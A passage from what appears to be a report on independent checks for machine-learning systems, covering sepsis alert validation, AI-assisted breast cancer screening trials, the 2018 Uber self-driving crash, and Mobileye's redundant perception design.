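Labels are harder to make independent. Many studies use a definition called Sepsis-3, which requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. Researchers usually infer the suspicion from a culture order and antibiotics. In such a study, a correct alert for a patient whose sepsis every doctor missed would count as a false alarm. The labelled onset time can also mislead. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases and recommended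 starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A warning three hours before that onset might therefore come four hours after a clinician would have wanted to treat.

Live alerts can also contaminate the labels. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help to classify the patient as a sepsis case, so the alert looks correct. Hospitals can avoid this by running a model with its scores hidden from staff before they switch on the alerts. To find cases that nobody treated, they would also need doctors to review a sample of full records without seeing the scores.

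### Tests of the revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. The training label now uses Sepsis-3 instead of billing codes, but the inputs still include medicines and procedures, so some leakage remains possible.

In 2025 Currey and Tarabichi tested it in one hospital's emergency department and reported an AUC of 0.90, against 0.77 for the original. Three studies in 2026 covered inpatients as well as emergency patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues) covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues) covered 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level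 Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues) covered 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine, also in Massachusetts. The last column below uses thresholds at which the model caught about 60% of the sepsis cases in each study.

| Study | Retrained locally | Alerts | AUC | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Yes | Live | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
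| Dutta and colleagues | Yes | Silent | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | No | Silent | 0.86 | 14.5% |

The revised model is better than the original, which Wong and colleagues ran in the background on the same patients and which had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84. Leakage also seems to have decreased. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the revised model's AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

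Dutta and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on Sepsis-3 when they ended their evaluation at the first order for a culture or intravenous antibiotics. Ending it at the first lactate test reduced the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. This matters because a lactate test was the first sign of clinicians' suspicion in nearly half of Kamran and colleagues' sepsis cases. But a measure of how many alerts are correct improved when the evaluation ended at the lactate test, so the mix of patients may also have changed.

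The results also depended on which patients the researchers counted. About two-thirds of Dutta and colleagues' encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and sepsis was very rare among them. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. Wong and colleagues left out 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan because the patients met the definition within an hour of arrival and had no blood count, which the model needs for a reliable early score. If those cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of sepsis cases there rather than 60%.

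Tuttle and colleagues questioned the usual way of scoring such models. For each patient with sepsis, they first took the highest score in the eight hours before onset. This gave an AUC of 0.86, but ward staff do not know when those eight hours have begun. They then tested scores hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Many hospitals silence repeat alerts for a while to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later, correct ones.

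The other two studies reported better results for individual scores, including an AUC of 0.84 over eight hours at Mass General Brigham. Local retraining and the method of averaging may each explain part of the difference.

None of these studies measured whether the revised model saves lives. Dutta and colleagues mention a before-and-after study of the original model in which the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44%, but they warn that greater awareness may have led staff to record milder cases, which by itself would lower the death rate.

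### FDA rules and who validates an update

The FDA regulates only some of the software that advises clinicians. Under a 2016 law, such software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria, which the agency interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

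A sepsis alarm does not qualify for this exemption. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, counts software as a device if it detects sepsis and alerts a clinician, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. People under time pressure are more likely to rely on an automated suggestion without checking it. Epic's alerts appear to fit this description, although the guidance is not binding.

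Independent review by a clinician is also different from external validation. A doctor can check that a patient's lactate is high, but cannot tell from one patient how many cases the model misses. Developers can provide that broader evidence before a product reaches hospitals. For example, *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* reports an AUC of 0.81 in external validation of another product, the Sepsis ImmunoScore.

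The FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan for updates to a regulated device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what risks they carry. If it follows the approved plan, it can release those changes without a new application. Significant changes outside the plan generally need a new application. In either case the manufacturer must validate the update, and the FDA does not generally require each hospital to repeat the validation on its own patients.

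Wong and colleagues nevertheless advise hospitals to test the revised model locally. In their results, catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that kept its old threshold after an update, or copied another hospital's, could therefore miss many more cases than it expected.

A hospital that retrains the model locally becomes partly its developer, so its own test is less independent than Michigan's was in 2021. Mass General Brigham trained the model on patients from early 2023 and tested it on patients from 2024. This kept the test data separate from the training data, but the same health system did both the training and the testing. For a critical use, AMLAS's rule would call for a test by people outside the group that retrained the model, and another after each retraining.

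Small hospitals may have too few cases to do this alone. Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals together recorded 102 cases of sepsis in five and a half months. A hospital that measured a detection rate of 60% from about 50 cases could say only that the true rate was probably between 46% and 74%. It would need to pool its data with similar hospitals or rely on the developer's evidence. An editorial published with the 2021 study said that more complex models might make local validation impossible for some hospitals. It called for developers either to publish how and where they had tested a model, or to provide code and data on request so that others could check it.

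## Breast screening where AI replaces one of two readers

Sepsis labels depend partly on doctors' suspicions, but a biopsy can show whether a suspicious area in a breast is cancer. Most European breast screening programmes also already have a second check on each decision, because two specialists, called readers, examine every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). Each reader either clears the woman or recommends recalling her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a panel decides, a step called arbitration. Researchers have been testing whether an AI system can replace one of the two readers.

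### How separate the two readers are

Double reading provides two independent judgements only if the second reader cannot see what the first decided. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) examined the records of 1.1 million women screened in England between 2012 and 2014. The computer hid the first reader's decision from the second reader for only 34% of the women.

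When the first reader recommended recalling a woman at her first screening, an unblinded second reader agreed 74.7% of the time and a blinded one 69.8%. Blinding made almost no difference to agreement when the first reader cleared her. If both readers want to recall a woman, most centres skip arbitration, so a second reader who goes along with a mistaken recall removes the step that might have corrected it. Cancer was found in 22.1% of recalled women at centres that blinded the second reader and 20.6% at centres that did not. But first readers at blinded centres also recalled fewer women. Blinding the second reader could not have affected the first, so the centres probably differed in other ways.

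*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) found in Scottish data that second readers agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves. This had no measurable effect on how many cancers the service detected.

A second reader who works independently of the first finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. In a Dutch programme with blinded readers, adding the second reader raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 screenings and recalls from 30 to 36 per 1,000, according to *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*.

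An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Many interval cancers were invisible at the screening or grew afterwards, but reviewers who re-examine the earlier mammogram find highly suspicious signs in about 20–30% of cases. In those cases both readers missed the signs, much as separately written programs can fail on the same inputs.

### ScreenTrustCAD: three separate readings

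In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital without seeing one another's results (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it, with the AI's findings in front of them, and decided whether to recall the woman.

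Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found:

| First-stage readers | Mammograms flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Screening found 11 more cancers and led to 73 fewer recalls when the AI replaced one of the two radiologists. The evidence was fairly independent of the product's developer, Lunit, which had not used the hospital's images to build the system but helped fund the study.

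The AI missed 23 of the 269 cancers, and the first radiologist caught 15 of those. The AI flagged all 19 cancers that both radiologists missed. The count leaves out any cancer that all three missed, because women cleared by every reader don't get a biopsy. These results are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that people and AI miss different cancers.

The AI missed about 9% of the cancers that the radiologists found. If it also missed 9% of those they overlooked, all three readers missed only about two cancers. But at the rates in the MASAI trial, described below, a group this size would have about 90 interval cancers. If 20–30% of them were visible in hindsight, the number missed by all three was closer to 20 than two. The comparison is crude, since the two studies used different AI systems and hindsight makes cancers easier to see. Still, it suggests some mammograms are hard for both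 people and AI, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict. Dembrower and colleagues planned to look for interval cancers in a later follow-up.

### MASAI: readers who know the AI's score

MASAI was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to either standard double reading or reading with an AI system called Transpara. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, set out the procedure for the AI group:

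1. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores below 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the total.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were to display these marks only after reading the images themselves.
4. The radiologists were to recall women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

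Most women in this group therefore had a single human reading, by someone who already knew the AI's result. Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists this result to create a "beneficial bias", in which they would search high-risk mammograms harder and be slower to recall women with low scores. The comparison group did not have fully separate readings either. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the second reader in the region's programme could normally see the first reader's assessment.

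Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, with 44% fewer readings in the AI group. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 in the AI group and 765 in the other.

The trial mainly tested whether more interval cancers would appear over the next two years with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 with standard double reading. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the totals as 82 and 93. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did, but the difference was too small to show that AI reduced interval cancers.

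Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% with AI (338 of 420 cancers) and 73.8% without (262 of 355). Most of the improvement came from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have turned up at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. However, most were small invasive cancers, and there was no increase in the least aggressive kind of in situ cancer (cancer that has not yet spread into surrounding tissue).

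The radiologists recalled only 39% of the women in the top 1% of scores, so they were not simply following the AI. A greater worry is that they could miss a cancer with a low score. In an earlier analysis of part of the trial, Lång and colleagues reported that the radiologists found six cancers among 30,464 women with scores from 1 to 7. At that rate, a radiologist has to read about 5,000 such mammograms to find one cancer, knowing beforehand that the AI gave each one a low score.

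### PRAIM: a label before reading and an alert after it

The German PRAIM study was much larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 461,818 women at 12 sites. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use viewing software with AI from Vara, a company where some of the researchers worked. A woman counted as part of the AI group if at least one of her two readers used the software.

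If the software classified a mammogram as clearly unsuspicious, it labelled it "normal" in the list of cases before anyone read it. These mammograms made up 59% of the AI group. For the most suspicious mammograms, the software showed nothing until the radiologist had recorded a decision. If the radiologist cleared one of these, the software marked the suspicious area and showed an alert with a prompt to look again.

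The alert kept the radiologist's judgement separate from the AI's because it appeared only after the radiologist had made theirs. Radiologists saw it for 2,233 women and changed their minds in 1,077 of those cases, and 204 of the women turned out to have cancer. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group, and the AI group had slightly fewer recalls.

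The adjustment was necessary because some radiologists read the "normal" mammograms with the AI software and then switched to their old software for the rest. This left more of the suspicious cases in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues tested their adjustment in several ways and got similar results, but a randomised trial would not have needed it.

The "normal" label may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. Among mammograms that the AI classified as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 women in the comparison group, where they did not use the AI software. The rate was a little over half as high in the AI group. The label could have made radiologists less careful, but they sent about 5% of these mammograms for discussion in both groups, which suggests otherwise. The cancer counts are also small, and a radiologist who noticed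 something odd might have switched software before reporting it.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, for example by accepting its answer despite evidence that it is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues tested for it in *Automation bias in mammography* (2023), an experiment discussed in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating presented as an AI system's, but the researchers had chosen these ratings, and 12 of them were wrong.

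| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists corrected only one error in five, and even the very experienced corrected fewer than half. A safety case that relied on these radiologists to catch the AI's mistakes would have to use those correction rates, not the radiologists' accuracy when working alone. The experiment took place outside normal practice, with no patients at risk and far more wrong suggestions than a good screening product should give, so the effect may differ in a clinic.

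Experience protected readers from the AI's errors better in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both with and without it.

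People can also trust AI too little. In ScreenTrustCAD, the panel recalled a smaller share of the women flagged by AI than of those flagged by radiologists. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that panel members were reluctant to act on a mammogram that two colleagues had already cleared.

The simplest protection against automation bias is to have radiologists record their own decision before they see the AI's result, as they did with PRAIM's alerts. ScreenTrustCAD went further and hid the result until the panel met. MASAI withheld the marks on the image at first, but not the risk score. None of these designs can guarantee full attention, because a radiologist who knows an alert will follow may come to depend on it. Lång and colleagues warn that good trial results could encourage over-reliance with time. Fourteen of their 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, so a service with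 newer staff might not get the same results.

### When every site uses the same AI

The MASAI trial is good evidence that screening can improve even as the readings become less independent. If the AI is accurate enough, it can add more than a second radiologist would have. For a woman deciding whether to attend, the number of cancers found and missed matters more than how independent the readings were.

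For the programme as a whole, however, independence still matters, because it affects whether anyone would notice if the AI got worse. Radiologists have different blind spots, so one pair might catch a cancer that another misses. If every site uses the same AI, they all share its blind spots. A blind spot may explain one result in MASAI, a trial of 100,000 women. Radiologists found more cancers of most types with AI, but only 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, compared with 40 without it. The difference could easily be chance, and the trial was too small to settle it.

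Suppose a site screens 20,000 women a year and normally finds about 170 cancers. A software update then causes it to miss 5% of them, or eight or nine a year. The yearly total would vary by about 13 through chance alone, so staff would probably not notice. The missed cancers would come to light months or years later, scattered among other interval cancers. A national programme could detect the drop by combining data from all its sites, but only if it recorded which version each site was using. (The figures in this example are invented.)

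Vara updated its software ten times during PRAIM, including three changes to the underlying AI models. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figure stayed at about 45%. The update made the AI agree more with the radiologists but no better at finding what they missed, so a test that used only cancers found at screening would have exaggerated the AI's value as a second reader.

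An AI can also behave differently in a new setting even without an update. ScreenTrustCAD's researchers used old mammograms to set a threshold that they expected to give 2% more true positives, but it gave 6% more. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google tried its system at 12 NHS sites, the live images differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold needed adjusting. As with the sepsis model, external validation at one hospital does not show how a system will perform at another.

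One safeguard is to test new versions of the software on old mammograms with known outcomes. The MASAI team planned to store the trial's images for this purpose. Such testing would reveal a loss of accuracy before it affected women, but it would not test how radiologists respond to the new version. A programme could also have two blinded radiologists read a random sample of current mammograms without AI. That would test the whole process, but it would take many readings because cancers with low scores are rare.

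### Trials and screening rules in 2026

England's National Health Service (NHS) began recruiting for the EDITH trial in November 2026. The trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Two specialists still review every mammogram in the NHS programme. EDITH will test whether one specialist is enough for most images, with AI as the second reader (Faisal, *NHS Launches the World's Largest AI Breast Screening Trial*, 2026). Women will take part unless they opt out. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists (*'Real potential but not a quick fix'*).

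Other countries have moved faster. Lund University reported after MASAI's final results that many Swedish regions had already started to introduce AI-supported screening. An expert panel says in its position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, that those results confirm a role for AI-supported reading in the future of mammography. In Germany, PRAIM took place under a binding national guideline that requires two radiologists to read each mammogram independently. Eisemann and colleagues want AI added to screening guidelines, but they say someone must first define when it may replace human double reading and settle who is legally responsible.

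European guidelines recommend double reading, but de Vries and colleagues noted in 2023 that the guidelines made no recommendation on blinding. A programme could therefore follow them while letting its second reader see the first one's decision. If there is still no recommendation on blinding when AI becomes one of the readers, each programme will have to decide whether radiologists see the AI's result before making their own decision.

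EDITH is large enough to estimate interval cancers much more precisely than MASAI could, but the estimate will take time. The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) states that participants are aged 50 to 71 and attend screening every three years. If recruitment takes the full three years, the last women recruited will not be due for their next mammogram until about 2032.

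## The 2018 Uber crash and a backup that was switched off

A backup in a self-driving car may have about a second to act. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own automated driving system, which detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car also had Volvo's emergency braking system, but this switched off whenever Uber's computer was driving. The human operator was looking down at a phone streaming a television show.

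### Three kinds of sensor, one world model

Uber's car carried a lidar unit, which measures distance with laser light, eight radars and a set of cameras. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software combined their data into one world model. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", using a priority scheme that favoured some tracking methods over others and accounted for how recent an observation was.

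The software then used the object's earlier positions and a goal typical of its class to predict where it would go. For example, it normally predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.

Two features of this design were dangerous together. The software ignored an object's earlier positions whenever the object's class changed, and it assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk. Away from a crosswalk, it could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

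### The last 5.6 seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence that the car recorded:

| Seconds before impact | Class (sensor) | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the lane to the car's left |
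| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other (lidar) | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | Fully in the car's path |

Software needs at least two positions to work out which way an object is moving. Each time the software changed Herzberg's class, it had only one position left to use. The radar had estimated her speed at the start, but when the lidar classified her as "other" 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object of unknown speed. When a class lasted long enough for some history to build up, the typical goal led the software to predict, wrongly, that she would travel along the lane rather than across it.

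About 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her on the right. She was walking from left to right, so the planned path led towards where she was going. Within 0.3 seconds the plan no longer worked, and the software detected an emergency for the first time.

No sensor had reported a fault. Lidar, radar and cameras work on different physical principles, so one can often make up for another's weakness. But the path-planning software and the braking software used the same world model, so its error affected both. Bloomfield and Rushby call the car's method of combining sensors particularly poor. They write that developers now use better methods, but that nobody knows how to provide assurance for those either.

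Long experience on the road had not prevented the error. Uber's fleet had already driven this route about 50,000 times.

### The one-second delay

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

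Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because of false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, a summary of the investigators' first findings, gives a similar reason, the risk of "erratic vehicle behavior".

After the delay, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

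A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests the car was about 22 metres from her when the delay began. If it had started braking then, under Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at a little over 30 mph, mainly because those limits made the braking build up slowly. With the faster build-up Uber later allowed, it would have hit her at about 22 mph. Removing the delay alone would have helped only modestly. By then, the software had already lost more than four seconds by failing to predict her path.

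### What Volvo's system might have done

Volvo's system, City Safety, had its own radar and camera. It could warn the driver of a likely collision and brake if the driver did not respond. Volvo had given Uber access to switch it off automatically, and the two companies gave the NTSB two reasons for switching it off. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system might misread the other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for which system took priority if both sent a braking command. Switching City Safety off broke no federal safety standard, because none required emergency braking.

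After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, varying her speed and crossing angle. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Even when the simulated driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 versions, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

These results are probably somewhat optimistic. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed. In addition, City Safety was designed to respond to pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, but the car was travelling at 43 to 45 mph until the last second.

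Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course, driving the same model of Volvo at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it. David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, told Claims Journal (2018) that it was "possible" the death would not have occurred if the system had been able to intervene.

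City Safety could have been useful here without being very reliable. It had different developers, used different sensors and did not depend on Uber's world model. It might still have failed on that dark road, but not because of Uber's changing classifications.

### One operator as the last safeguard

With City Safety off, the car depended on its operator in the situations where Uber's software withheld hard braking. The NTSB found that she had looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her last glance down began six seconds before the crash and lasted five. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent the collision.

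An operator who looks away for a third of a trip will miss roughly a third of the emergencies that last only a moment. Attention also tends to fall as the automation improves, because people are worse at noticing rare failures. The Uber operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Her failures therefore could not be independent of the software's performance, since a long run of good driving made her less likely to be watching when it went wrong.

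Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record the system's behaviour. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. Other companies, including GM's Cruise, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019).

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber reviewed video from the cameras inside its cars and caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It dismissed nine of them. These reviews were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

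### What investigators said about the company

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It also found that Uber contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of protection against their complacency, and it blamed all three on an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

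The Advanced Technologies Group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations acted as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. The group therefore had no separate team to ask what would happen if the software failed to predict a pedestrian's path while the operator was looking away.

Uber had foreseen the hazard of jaywalking pedestrians, but the software's designers left it out. The company used motorised dummies on a closed course to train operators to look out for jaywalkers, and operators said they routinely met them on the road. Criticising the omission therefore doesn't depend on hindsight, which Appicharla (2024), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, warns leads people to exaggerate what others should have foreseen.

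### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed about nine months later, in December, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command took priority, so City Safety could stay on.

Uber also changed its own software to keep an object's history when its class changed and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. Each car again had two operators, and a camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. A new safety department, independent of the development and testing teams, took over operational safety and training.

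When Uber ran the crash data through its revised software, it recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This shows that Uber had fixed the known fault, but it is weak evidence about other situations, because the same crash had prompted many of the changes. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but only at speeds up to 25 mph, at which a car can stop in less than a third of the distance it needs at 45 mph.

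The NTSB recommended that Uber finish building a formal safety management system, which the company expected to take until 2024. Another developer bought Uber's self-driving unit, and the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists the recommendation as closed in April 2024.

### A simple brake or a second learned system

The crash raises the question of whether a backup should be a simple braking system without machine learning or a second learned system that interprets more of the scene. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the simple system's interventions crude, while the learned system is as hard to assure as the learned monitors for landing cameras.

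Tempe illustrates the main attraction of a simple brake, which is that it does not need to know what an object is. Herzberg was partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 28 metres away. On that road it could have stopped in about 21 metres with full braking. A system that braked for any solid object in the lane would therefore have had just enough room, with about a third of a second to spare for the brakes to take effect. (City Safety is not quite this simple, because it has to recognise pedestrians and cyclists.)

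Engineers can also establish what a simple algorithm will and will not detect. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), Bansal, Kim and colleagues derived strict bounds for a conventional lidar algorithm. They say nobody had done this for perception based on neural networks. *Perception Simplex* (2022) describes a runtime monitor that uses such algorithms to find obstacles a neural network has missed, and acts if there is a risk of collision. In simulations, the monitor handled these faults predictably.

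However, Uber's software had detected Herzberg but predicted the wrong path for her, so a monitor that only looked for missed obstacles might have found nothing wrong. To help in Tempe, the monitor would also have had to check whether the car was about to hit something the network had already detected.

A simple brake also leaves many hazards uncovered. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories, only some of which involve forward collisions. In tests by the American Automobile Association, the emergency braking in current cars helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against side-on collisions at intersections. Braking also doesn't help when a robotaxi gets in the way of a fire engine. The counterargument is that a backup doesn't need to determine how a dangerous situation arose, because in the last second a car can do little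 except brake or swerve.

Abrupt braking has its own risks. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say whether hard braking caused any of these collisions, but a backup that often braked for harmless objects would probably cause more rear-end collisions.

A learned system can act earlier and more gently. In the simulations, Uber's revised software started braking more than four seconds before impact, compared with 1.4 seconds for Volvo's. But the original software had the same kinds of sensor and failed to use most of the warning time they provided. A second learned system could fail in a similar way, even if it had its own perception system.

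Bloomfield and Rushby would use both a simple backup and a learned one, in layers like those of a nuclear plant. Suppose the main system correctly identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A simple brake would detect only an obstruction and stop the car hard. A learned safety system, layered between the two, could change lanes before the brake engaged.

They also suggest fitting several simple backups, each for a narrow set of conditions. Radar with emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while cameras that look further ahead could allow the car to slow sooner on a highway. Another component would have to recognise the conditions and choose the right backup. That component would need strong assurance too, because a wrong choice could leave the car on a highway with a backup designed for slow traffic.

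## Mobileye's two perception systems and how much the second one adds

Mobileye, an Israeli company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, divides perception into two subsystems so that each builds its own world model, whereas all the sensors in Uber's test car fed a single one. One subsystem uses only cameras, and the other uses only radar and lidar. Mobileye intends each to be able to drive the car alone.

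Mobileye says that using two perception systems makes its cars safer and greatly reduces the amount of driving data it needs to validate them, because both systems have to miss a hazard before the car misses it. The size of the benefit depends on how often the two systems fail together.

### Two world models instead of one

Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes two development cars the company built, one that drives on cameras alone and one on radar and lidar alone. A production car relies mainly on the camera subsystem, and the radar-lidar subsystem adds safety. Mobileye also uses technology from the camera subsystem in SuperVision, a driver-assistance product in which the human driver remains responsible and serves as the second check.

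The common alternative is early fusion, in which the software combines data from all the sensors before building a single world model. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, a paper from Mobileye's parent company Intel, Weast (2020) objects that a fused system depends on every sensor working, so mud on a camera lens or a metal plate that confuses the radar could corrupt the whole model. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, says that a car with separate subsystems can keep driving safely when one fails, while a car with early fusion has to stop immediately.

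Early fusion has the advantage of combining weak evidence. A pedestrian in dark clothes might be too faint for the camera subsystem to report and return an echo too weak for the radar-lidar subsystem. A fused system could detect that both signals come from the same place.

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, argue that fused networks are bad at learning to do this. They give a toy example with three sources of information, each wrong with a small probability ε. Two sources, which stand for radar and lidar, are easy to learn. The third, which stands for the camera, is much harder. If a developer trains a separate network on each source and takes a majority vote, the error falls to roughly ε². A single network trained on all three soon learns the two easy sources, and then has little to gain from the third because its answers are already nearly always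 right. Its error stays at ε for about 1/ε times as long as it would take to learn the camera alone, or 1,000 times as long if ε is one in 1,000. But the example assumes that the three sources err independently, so it is not evidence that real sensors do.

### What happens when the subsystems disagree

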